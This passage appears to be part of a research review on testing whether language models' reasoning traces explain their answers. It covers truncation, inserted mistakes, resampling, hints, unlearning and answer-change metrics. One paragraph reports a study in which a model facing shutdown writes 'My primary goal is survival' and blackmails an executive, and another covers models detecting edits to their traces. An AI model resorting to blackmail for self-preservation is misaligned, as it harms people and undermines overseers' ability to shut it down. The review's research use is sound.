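The model also depends on the steps while it is writing them. When Garcia stopped it at different points in its own traces, it gave the right answer 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 56% after the whole trace. So a corruption test on a finished trace shows how the model reads that trace, which may be quite different from how it wrote it. Using the model's own traces doesn't remove this problem, since it followed a wrong final line 69% of the time in those and 63% of the time in the supplied traces.

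The effect is weaker in larger models, but it also depends on the exact prompt. In one version of the test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong final line in 59% of cases, compared with 6% for the 14B model and 1% for the 32B model in the same family. In a version with a more forceful ending, the 7B model followed the wrong line in 100% of cases. The paper's summary compares this 100% with the 1% from the first version, which exaggerates the decline. Model size isn't the only factor, since the newer Qwen3-14B still followed the wrong line 48% of the time.

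Garcia presents the corruption test as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method. In their mistake test, however, the model rewrote everything after the mistake, which removed the original answer line. The criticism applies better to their truncation test. Their printed example of a trace ends with "The correct answer is choice (D)", and the first cut from the end removes exactly that sentence.

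Garcia recommends three checks before drawing conclusions from a corruption test: measure accuracy with the question alone, record where the trace states the answer, and corrupt every position instead of one. The most direct control is to repeat the test with the answer statement removed, but this can introduce errors. In some runs Garcia replaced the statement with a line about verifying the computation, and Phi-3-mini, another small model, then reversed the sign of 58 answers out of 100. A blander replacement avoided that error, but Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy on uncorrupted solutions still fell from 61% to 27%, so the control condition needs an uncorrupted run of its own.

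### Replacing one sentence by resampling it

To measure the importance of a single step, a researcher can remove it or put something else in its place. *LIFT* (2025), which describes a training method, scores a step by how far the log-probability of the original answer $a$ falls when a different statement replaces the step:

$$\text{score} = \log \frac{p(a \mid q, c)}{p(a \mid q, c')}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the original trace and $c'$ is the trace with the replacement. This measure captures effects too small to change the answer. For example, a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the same answer most likely but scores 0.41. But if the later steps stay in place, they may repeat what the replaced step established. Deleting "the hypotenuse is 13" has little effect when the next line reads "5 + 12 + 13".

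Resampling avoids this by letting the model rewrite everything that follows. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They picked ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after, and compared the final answers.

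A model that restarts just before a sentence will often write much the same sentence again, which reveals nothing about what happens without it. The researchers therefore kept only the continuations whose new sentence differed enough in meaning, according to a numerical similarity score. If $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, $A$ the final answer with the original and $A'$ the final answer without it, then

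$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. As an invented example, suppose 90% of continuations reach 30 when the trace includes "First find the hypotenuse" and 60% do when it includes something else. If all the other continuations give the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

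Bogdan and colleagues also measured importance with forced answers, by interrupting the model before and after each sentence. Calculations ranked highest by this method, whereas plans and moments of doubt or backtracking ranked highest by resampling. In the triangle example, a forced answer straight after "First find the hypotenuse" is no better than one before it, because the model hasn't calculated the length yet. The line "√169 = 13" improves a forced answer a great deal, but the plan ranks higher under resampling because a model that has adopted it would almost always write that line anyway. A claim that a step "matters" should therefore name the method used. Resampling also needs questions on which the model's answers vary, so these results provide little evidence about problems the model always gets right.

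A deleted idea can also return several sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly and count how many rounds it takes before an idea stays away, a number they call its resilience. In their fictional scenario, the model is an email assistant that is about to be shut down and finds evidence that the executive in charge is having an affair. In some runs the model resorts to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after roughly one to four rounds, and removing them completely hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. When the researchers removed a sentence only once and let its content return, all the categories looked about equally important.

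This stricter measure uses only the continuations in which the idea never comes back, and those may differ from the others in other ways. For example, the model may have taken up a different plan early on and had no further reason to mention the idea. Some of the difference in outcome would then come from the new plan.

### Hand-made text and text the model might have written

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the new sentence is resampled from the model in that context, and off-policy if a researcher writes the sentence or copies it from another trace. An off-policy sentence may be one the model would almost never have produced there. Most of the mistakes and corrections described so far are off-policy.

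They compared the two in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested an alternative or otherwise gave the model a reason to stop. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model's other traces. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and chose those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little on average. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

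The researchers also classified the text immediately after each insertion. The table gives the share of insertions that had no visible effect on that text, including in a separate test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
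| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two decision scenarios, the models ignored resampled sentences least often. In mathematics, they ignored resampled sentences most often, and handwritten sentences had a visible effect nine times out of ten. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. In the decision scenarios, resampled sentences may also have had more effect partly because they were more relevant. One handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go anywhere, whereas a resampled sentence continues from what the model has just written. An editor could test whether relevance matters by handwriting sentences as specific as the resampled ones.

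If hand-made text has weaker effects, the reason might be that models recognise it as foreign. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on four large open-weight models. The researchers altered half of the traces and asked each model whether its trace had been changed, so guessing would score 50%. The models were warned that tampering was possible, but their accuracy was usually only slightly above 50%, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

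The models were about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own, which suggests they notice odd reasoning in general rather than recognising their own style. When Napa and colleagues told the models that a trace had been changed and asked where, the models located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. For a deleted or paraphrased step, the success rate was in the low single digits.

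These results make it less likely that a model detects an experiment and deliberately changes its behaviour. Hand-made edits can still cause problems, because a model may drop an awkward sentence and return to its earlier line of thought without being able to report that anything was wrong. Macar and colleagues observed this kind of response. Napa and colleagues also could not test the leading proprietary models, because their providers don't let outsiders supply an edited trace.

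### Hints in the prompt

Adding a hint changes the prompt but not the question, and the model writes a new trace. Researchers usually do this to test whether the hint changes the answer and whether the trace mentions the hint.

Macar and colleagues transplant text to separate the hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace. They take the opening sentences of a trace that the model wrote with a hint, place them after the same question without the hint, and sample 100 completions. If the hinted answer is still unusually common, those sentences carry some of the hint's influence. They repeat this with one more sentence each time to find where the influence enters. In their 40 questions, it mostly built up gradually.

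To find those questions, they ran each candidate 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept the ones where the hinted answer became more common by over 10 percentage points. Even with this many runs, if a model chooses the hinted option half the time regardless of the hint, an increase that large will appear by chance about 7% of the time. A fresh set of runs on the selected questions would show how much of the effect is real. Replacing the hint with a sentence of similar length that names no option, such as a remark that a professor found the question interesting, would help check whether the answer changes simply because a sentence was added.

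### Changes inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can alter its computation without changing the text. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence of a trace, so that the sentence could no longer directly influence later tokens, and measured how the probabilities of those tokens shifted. This isolates direct links between sentences, but it puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. They therefore compared the results with those from resampling. The two sets of results were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

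Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal features that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it answers after a trace. They found these with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then subtracted the shared features from the direct run and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Removing almost anything might lower that probability, so they also removed an equal number of random features that were active but not shared, and a set matched for the overall size of the change. These controls had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the shared features matter to the answer, but weaker evidence about the trace, because the main test alters a run that has no trace.

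Unlearning goes further and changes the model's parameters. Martin Tutek and colleagues introduced this test in 2025. They train the model to make the content words of one reasoning step less likely, while trying to preserve its other behaviour. They then ask the question again without a reasoning trace. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model was relying on the knowledge in that step.

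Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, a paper from a student workshop, checked whether the training itself could be responsible. They repeated the procedure with an unrelated sentence of similar length, and again with the words of the original step in random order. Averaged over four sets of questions, the answers of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model changed as follows:

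| What the model unlearned | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|
| The actual step | 36.3% |
| The same words, shuffled | 24.7% |
| An unrelated sentence | 22.1% |

Unlearning irrelevant text produced about three fifths of the original effect. It reduced the model's grasp of the target step only about a tenth as much as the real procedure did, so accidental removal of that step doesn't explain the result. The difference of 14.2 points is a better estimate of the step's own contribution than 36.3%, although Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction may not isolate it exactly. The shuffled version is a stricter control, but a model might still infer the original meaning from the jumbled words.

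The scoring rule makes the control even more necessary. A question counts as changed if unlearning *any* of its steps changes the answer, so a question with a longer trace has more chances to count. If each step had an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer by accident, a question with four steps would count as changed 19% of the time, and one with ten steps 40% of the time. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that the rate rises with the number of steps, including in the control conditions.

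### Which control goes with which intervention

Every intervention in the table also needs the resampling baseline, because chance alone can change a trace or an answer.

| Intervention | Control | What the control helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Repeat with the answer statement removed, and with no trace at all | The cut only deleted the answer, or the model never needed the trace |
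| Inserted mistake | Placebo edit at the same point, followed by the same forced answer or continuation | Any edit there would have changed the answer |
| Paraphrase | Rerun from the same point with the original wording | The new continuation differs only by chance |
| Filler text | Rerun with an empty trace and with several lengths of filler | The unusual text did harm that hides a benefit |
| One step removed or replaced | Rerun with the step kept, and an irrelevant replacement of equal length | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
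| Hint in the prompt | Rerun without the hint, and with a sentence of equal length that names no answer | The extra text, and not its suggestion, moved the answer |
| Change to activations | Random change of equal size | Any damage to the computation lowers the answer's probability |
| Unlearning a step | Unlearning an irrelevant step of equal length, and the same step with its words shuffled | The training itself, or the loss of particular words, changed the answer |

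## How much the answer changed

Once the edited runs and their controls are complete, the simplest score is the share of final answers that differ. Let $a_i$ be the answer to question $i$ before the intervention and $a_i'$ the answer after it. Over $N$ questions,

$$\text{answer change rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i' \neq a_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

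The formula needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. For multiple-choice questions, the scorer compares letters. For arithmetic, a program can take the last number from each response, as the *LIFT* experiments did to mark answers right or wrong, so that "30" and "The perimeter is 30 cm" match. Free-form sentences are harder to compare, but a workable rule is to count two as the same only if each implies the other. The two answers in the RFC 3866 example differ under that rule but match under one that compares only their conclusions. Either rule is defensible, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

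Extraction can also fail. Lanham and colleagues dropped their two smallest models from a set of addition problems because those models didn't consistently return an integer. A program that finds no answer in the edited run may record a formatting problem as a changed answer, so failed extractions should be counted separately.

### Answer change and accuracy

An edit can turn a right answer wrong, turn a wrong answer right, or swap one wrong answer for another. All of these count as answer changes, but the first two cancel in accuracy and the last doesn't affect it:

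$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}} - n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N}$$

$$\text{answer change rate} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}} + n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{other wrong}}}{N}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After an edit, 12 right answers become wrong, 11 wrong answers become right, and 8 wrong answers become different wrong answers. Accuracy falls by one point, but 31% of the answers have changed.

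A reasoning trace can change a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, Lanham and colleagues' model scored 42% without a trace and 43% with one. Yet cutting traces short changed the model's answers more on LogiQA than on any other task in the study except algebra.

The same point weakens their results from the filler and paraphrase tests. They scored both by accuracy, which can stay flat even when many answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong. Zaman and Srivastava score the filler test by answer change instead. They take hinted questions whose traces never mention the hint, replace each trace with a single ellipsis, and count the trace as faithful if the answer changes. They compare the new answer with the one the model gave to the hinted question. Comparing it with the answer to the question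 without the hint would mix the effect of removing the trace with the effect of adding the hint.

### How often answers change with no edit

Suppose a model answers A in 70% of runs and B in 30%. Two runs of the same prompt then disagree 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. If an edit changes the split to 50% A and 50% B, an unedited run and an edited run disagree 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. A paper that reported only the 50% would suggest that the edit changes half the answers, when the disagreement rate is 8 points above the 42% expected from resampling alone.

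In general, if $p_a$ is the probability of answer $a$ before the edit and $q_a$ its probability afterwards,

$$\text{baseline} = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2 \qquad\quad \text{disagreement after the edit} = 1 - \sum_a p_a q_a$$

and the excess is the second minus the first. This is the right correction for an answer change rate, but it isn't a good measure of how far the edit moved the model. If an edit makes the same model more certain, so that it answers A in 95% of runs, edited and unedited runs disagree only 32% of the time. The excess is then −10 points, even though the edit had a larger effect than the first one.

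Total variation distance avoids this by comparing the two distributions directly:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p_a - q_a|$$

The total variation distance is 20 points for the first edit and 25 for the second. However the edited and unedited runs are paired, at least that share of the pairs must have different answers. Some papers leave out the factor of one half. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) sums the absolute differences when tracking a model's answers from one step to the next, so a shift of 20 points appears as 0.40.

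Estimating total variation takes many runs per question. With 10 edited and 10 unedited runs of the 70/30 model, the two sets of answers would differ by about 16 points on average even if the edit did nothing. With 100 runs of each, they would differ by about 5 points. Researchers who can do only a few runs per question are better off reporting disagreement alongside its baseline, pooled over many questions.

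Others remove the randomness with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token. The baseline then drops to zero, at least in principle, but small effects can look large. A model that favours A by 51 to 49 will always answer A, and an edit that shifts it two points towards B will always flip the answer. If the model favours A by 95 to 5, an edit could shift it by 40 points without changing the answer.

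Placebo edits provide a second baseline. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning, compares the answer change rate after edits that alter the clinical evidence, $C_D$, with the rate after edits that should make no difference, $C_P$. It averages $C_D$ and $1 - C_P$ into one score, which works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}C_D + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - C_P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(C_D - C_P)$$

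A model that never changes its diagnosis and a model that changes it after every edit both score 0.5. These are very different failures, so the two rates are worth reporting separately. The paper also criticizes answer change rates in general for giving every flip the same weight. In medicine, a change from a harmless condition to an emergency matters far more than a change between two harmless ones.

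### The area over the curve

Most of the standard tests go back to Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiments, which used eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 traces for each question. For the truncation test, they cut traces short after different numbers of sentences and plotted how often the model's answer matched its answer after the full trace. They summarised each curve by the area above it, so a larger area means the answer settled later.

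Here is one such area worked by hand. Suppose the traces have four sentences, and the truncated answer matches the full one 50% of the time with no sentences, then 60%, 80%, 95% and finally 100%. Each sentence is a quarter of the way along the horizontal axis. By the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, the area under the curve is

$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{0.50}{2} + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95 + \tfrac{1.00}{2}\right) = 0.775$$

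and the area over it is 1 − 0.775 = 0.225. Lanham and colleagues computed an area for each length of trace and averaged them, weighting each length by how common it was. They did the same for the inserted mistakes, using the match between the original answer and the answer the model reached after continuing from the mistake.

| Task | Area, truncation | Area, inserted mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
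|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
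| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The two tests rank the tasks in nearly the same order, which is some evidence that neither result is an artifact of one kind of edit. The area for mistakes is larger on every task, possibly because a mistake misleads the model, while a cut only withholds information. But the model also resamples the rest of its trace after a mistake, so some of those answers would have changed even if the original sentence had been left in place.

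Very different curves can have the same area. If the match stayed at about 74% from zero to three sentences and then jumped to 100%, the area would again be 0.225. Only the last sentence would change the answer in this case, perhaps by stating it, whereas in the first example the answer settles gradually. The largest possible area also depends on the length of the trace. A truncation curve always ends at 100%, so under the trapezoid rule the area for a trace of $n$ sentences can't exceed $1 - 1/(2n)$, which is 0.5 for one sentence and 0.875 for four. Comparing areas between a model that writes short traces and one that writes long traces is therefore risky without the curves.

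### Measures that register a partial change

An answer change rate ignores any shift too small to alter the answer. If a researcher can read the model's probabilities, two graded measures are available. Let $z$ be the probability of the original answer before the intervention and $z'$ its probability afterwards. The drop in probability is $z - z'$, and the drop in log-probability is $\ln z - \ln z'$, the quantity that the *LIFT* score uses. The examples in this table are invented:

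| Probability before → after | Answer changes? | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.60 | No | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 → 0.01 | Yes | 0.39 | 3.69 |
| 0.99 → 0.01 | Yes | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 0.99 → 0.0001 | Yes | 0.99 | 9.20 |

The first two rows show the same drop in probability, but after one edit the answer was still clearly the most likely, while after the other it had almost no probability left. The last two rows look alike on every measure except log-probability. Because log-probability is so sensitive, a few cases in which the answer became extremely unlikely can dominate an average.

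A log-probability drop of $s$ means that the original answer became $e^s$ times less likely. *LIFT* measured this drop after replacing one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact and letting the model rewrite the later steps. For a comparison version of Mistral-7B, fine-tuned only on final answers, the drop averaged 1.16 per step on grade-school word problems, a factor of about 3, but only 0.07 on yes-or-no questions that need several facts. A "static" version of the measurement, which leaves the later steps unchanged, can give a larger drop, although *LIFT* describes it as the more conservative estimate. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the same model's drop was 2.05 with the static version and 1.04 with rewriting. A model that rewrites the later steps has a chance to recompute whatever the edit removed.

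Very high scores may not be good evidence of reasoning. When selecting training data, *LIFT* discarded traces with scores above 8, because an answer's probability also falls sharply when the edited trace turns into gibberish.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work with logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to tokens before converting them into probabilities. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and look at the margin $m$, the logit of the best correct token minus the logit of the best incorrect one. Their measure is normalised logit difference decay, or NLDD:

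$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}}/S - m_{\text{corrupt}}/S}{|m_{\text{clean}}/S|}$$

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. If it falls to zero, NLDD is 100, and if the wrong answer scores higher than the right one, NLDD exceeds 100. A negative NLDD means the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer.

$S$, the typical spread of a model's logits on uncorrupted traces, appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. Ye and colleagues include it to compare models with different logit scales, particularly Gemma-2, which compresses extreme logits, but all the normalisation comes from dividing by the clean margin. This division removes a difference in scale between models, but it also inflates the result for questions on which the model was barely confident to begin with.

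Their results still show an effect that an answer change rate would miss. On 100 logic puzzles about invented creatures, NLDD averaged 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 20.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B. (These figures come from the paper's tables; its running text swaps the first two models.) Gemma got 99% of the puzzles right. An answer change rate would count its unchanged answers as no effect, but its margin for the correct answer grew by about half when the trace went wrong. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's trace interferes with an answer it has already computed. They may be right, but their edit also shortens the trace, so the model might just do better with less text. On grade-school mathematics, all three models had large positive scores, between 61 and 97. These scores use only the first token of the answer, which is a weak proxy for the full answer in any model that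 splits numbers into digits, since 30 and 31 start with the same digit.

### Removing the trace, replacing it, or replacing the question

Changing the prompt and letting the model write a new trace gives the prompt's total effect, direct and through the trace. The other measures hold one part fixed. If $a(x, c)$ is the model's answer to prompt $x$ with trace $c$, and $c(x')$ is the trace it writes for an altered prompt $x'$, the total effect is the share of questions for which

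$$a(x', c(x')) \neq a(x, c)$$

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, set out four measures that each isolate a narrower dependence. Three of them are answer change rates over $M = 500$ questions:

$$\text{filler tokens} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a(x_i, \text{"..."}) \neq a(x_i, c_i)]$$

$$\text{controlled indirect effect} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a(x_i, c_i') \neq a(x_i, c_i)]$$

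$$\text{controlled direct effect} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a(x_i', c_i) \neq a(x_i, c_i)]$$

Here $c_i'$ is a counterfactual trace and $x_i'$ a counterfactual question, both written by a stronger model. The fourth is the truncation test, with $\text{AUC}_i$ as the area under the curve for question $i$:

$$\text{early answering} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (1 - \text{AUC}_i)$$

For the direct effect, a low score counts as faithful, because the answer should follow the trace when the trace stays the same. For the other three, a high score counts as faithful.

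On ARC Easy, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.042 on filler tokens, 0.029 on early answering, 0.962 on the indirect effect and 0.358 on the direct effect. It changed its answer 4% of the time when its trace was removed and 96% of the time when the trace was replaced with a different one. Removing a trace tests whether the model needs it. Llama usually doesn't, since it gets 92% of these questions right and can evidently answer most of them from the question alone. Replacing a trace tests whether a different one can override the model's own answer, and a well-written argument for another option nearly always does. Reports that a model "depends on its trace" should specify which kind of dependence they mean.

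The direct effect has a different problem. A model given a new question with an old trace may detect the mismatch and answer the new question correctly, which this measure counts as a failure.

Wang and colleagues subtract the direct effect from 1, take the geometric mean of the four scores, and use that mean to evaluate a method for making models follow their traces. One part of the method blocks the model from attending to the question while it writes the answer. On ARC Easy, this alone raised the filler score from 0.042 to 0.610. The model was still 93.4% accurate, so it can answer from a complete trace. But when the question is hidden and the trace is replaced with an ellipsis, the model sees only the answer options. A model that guessed among four options would change its answer about 75% of the time. The higher score therefore reflects what the researchers hid from the model, and is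 weak evidence about whether an ordinary model's traces explain its answers.

### Three measures on the same answers

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of measure. It tests whether models rely more on their traces in languages with less training text. Four open-weight models answered the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Half the subject areas mostly tested knowledge, such as world religions, and half tested reasoning, mostly mathematics.

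They edited each trace in four ways and computed all three measures: the drop in probability, the drop in log-probability and the answer change rate. For the knowledge subjects, the table gives each measure's slope, which is how much it changes when a language has ten times as much text. A negative slope means models rely more on the trace in languages with less text. An asterisk marks a slope significant at the 5% level.

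| Edit | Probability | Log-probability | Answer change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third | 0.015 | −0.08 | 0.013 |
| Replace every character with a dot | −0.014 | −0.15* | −0.002 |
| Replace one word with its opposite | −0.020* | −0.16* | −0.014* |
| Paraphrase the first three quarters | −0.015* | −0.22* | −0.012* |

The columns have different units, so only their signs and significance are comparable. All three measures lead to the same conclusion about the one-word mistake and the paraphrase. For the dots, log-probability suggests that models rely more on their traces in low-resource languages, but the answer change rate shows practically no effect. The likely reason, as in the invented examples above, is that log-probability captures how improbable the original answer became, while the answer change rate records only whether the answer changed.

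Resck and colleagues conclude that the measures broadly agree, which is fair for their main comparison. The slope was lower for knowledge than for reasoning in 11 of the 12 combinations of edit and measure, and significantly lower in seven. The exception was the paraphrase measured by answer changes, where the difference was +0.003, compared with −0.19 in log-probability.

They also split the average log-probability drop into two factors, which is useful well beyond this study:

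$$\text{average drop} \approx \text{share of answers that move} \times \text{average drop when they move}$$

An answer counts as moved if its log-probability falls by more than 0.01. On knowledge questions, changing one word moved 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, with no significant difference in how far they moved. On reasoning questions, answers also moved more often in low-resource languages, but by a smaller amount. These two trends cancelled out, so the average change was flat across languages.

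The Yoruba results may not hold for all the Yoruba questions, because the models produced a usable trace and answer for only 35% of them, compared with 97% of the English questions.

### Reliance on the trace or ability to do without it

Lanham and colleagues then compared models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured only how often a model gives the same answer with no trace as with a full one, which is the first point of the truncation curve. On seven of the eight tasks, their 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, the two answers matched more often for larger models and for easier sums. They took these results as evidence that more capable models often write less faithful reasoning.

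A simpler reading is that large models can do easy questions without writing anything down. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested the measure on three families of open models. They found a similar pattern in some of them, with the matching rate first falling and then rising as models grew. But the smallest models had high matching rates because they couldn't do the tasks and tended to pick the same letter whatever the question was.

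To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and asked again without a trace. They then divided the matching rate by the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter before and after the shuffle:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{share with the same answer with and without a trace}}{\text{share with the same letter after shuffling}}$$

A higher score is supposed to mean less faithful reasoning. Before the correction, the score had almost no linear relation to accuracy ($R^2 = 0.025$, where 1 would be a perfect fit), but afterwards $R^2$ was 0.74. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the score may largely reflect accuracy and caution against using it to measure faithfulness.

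Some of that correlation comes from the correction itself. A model that always picks option A has a matching rate of 100%, and so does a model that answers every four-option question correctly with or without a trace. After shuffling, the first model still picks A every time, so its score is 1. The second follows the correct option to its new position and picks its old letter only 25% of the time, so its score is 4. The division separates habit from knowledge, as intended, but it also raises the scores of accurate models, so the jump from 0.025 to 0.74 is weaker evidence than it looks.

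The objection still holds without it, though. The second model would get the worst possible score even if it worked through every step of every trace, because it could have reached the same answers without them. Lanham and colleagues themselves accept that a trace written after the answer is settled may still be faithful.

Resck and colleagues respond by claiming only that their scores measure *reliance*, which they expect to be highest where a model knows least. In world religions, accuracy fell from about 80% in English to 30% in Yoruba, while the share of answers changed by a one-word mistake rose from 2% to about 10%. To check that they weren't just measuring accuracy, they repeated the analysis on correct answers only. The slope for knowledge questions halved, from −0.16 to −0.08, and was no longer significant, but the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions remained. Accuracy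 therefore seems to explain a good part of the language effect, though probably not all of it. A more direct check would be to report the answer change rate separately for questions the model can and can't answer without a trace.

Angdembay and colleagues extend the objection to individual traces. They used a public benchmark in which people had labelled about 1,300 traces as faithful or unfaithful, and measured how well various scores predict the labels. One score is the average absolute change in the answer's probability when each step is removed in turn, so a high value should indicate a faithful trace. Its AUC was 0.349, worse than guessing. Whether the answer was wrong predicted an "unfaithful" label with an AUC of 0.696, better than any score computed from the traces by formula, because 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers.

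The step-removal score did even worse on correct answers alone, at 0.333, so accuracy can't fully explain the poor result. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is removed, while a model that is rationalising an answer may depend more on the exact text. If they are right, low dependence on individual steps can be a sign of sound reasoning, though researchers usually interpret it the opposite way.

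The human labels may partly reflect plausibility, but the same reversal appeared on hinted questions, where the researchers based the labels on the hint's effect rather than readers' judgements.

Other work has tried to test the measures on cases where the truth is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), also by Zaman and Srivastava, uses edited models to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, and counts how often a measure ranks the faithful one higher. Wang and colleagues cite it as finding that filler tokens and early answering are among the most reliable measures, and Angdembay and colleagues cite it as finding that prominent measures often fail to beat random baselines. Both findings can be true if the measures are weak overall. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the "ground truth" in such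 tests depends on particular tasks and constructions, and recommends reporting several measures together because each captures a different aspect of faithfulness.

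## Whether the trace changed, and whether it supports the answer

Once a researcher has chosen a rule for comparing final answers, any two answers either match or differ. Traces are harder to compare because a model can reword every sentence without changing its argument, or change the argument by changing a single number. A trace change rate therefore means little unless the researcher states whether a change is in the wording, the claims, or how the claims support one another.

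### Words, meaning and structure

The table compares three other traces with this short one for the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm: "The hypotenuse is 13 cm. Adding the three sides gives 30 cm."

| Other trace | Word edits | Steps with the same meaning | Which claim supports which |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The longest side measures 13 cm. So the perimeter comes to 30 cm." | 7 of 13 (0.54) | 2 of 2 | Same as the original |
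| "The hypotenuse is 14 cm. Adding the three sides gives 31 cm." | 2 of 12 (0.17) | 0 of 2 | Same shape, different claims |
| "The perimeter is 30 cm, so the hypotenuse is 13 cm." | 7 of 12 (0.58) | 2 of 2 | Reversed |

The reworded trace in the top row makes the same argument as the original, but more than half its words would have to change to match. The word edits are an edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

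$$\text{normalised edit distance} = \frac{\text{Lev}(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}$$

By this measure, the trace with the wrong hypotenuse is much closer to the original than the reworded trace. *HEART* (2025) counts single characters instead of words, which has the same weakness. *ARCHER* (2026) applies the formula to sequences of actions and arithmetic operations when it compares a model's trace with a reference solution. This removes the effect of wording, but a trace that performs the right types of operation on the wrong numbers would have a distance of zero from the reference.

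Researchers often use embeddings to compare the meanings of texts. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.950 between original traces and versions reworded to keep their information, and 0.889 between original traces and summaries. These scores are fairly close, given how much a summary usually leaves out.

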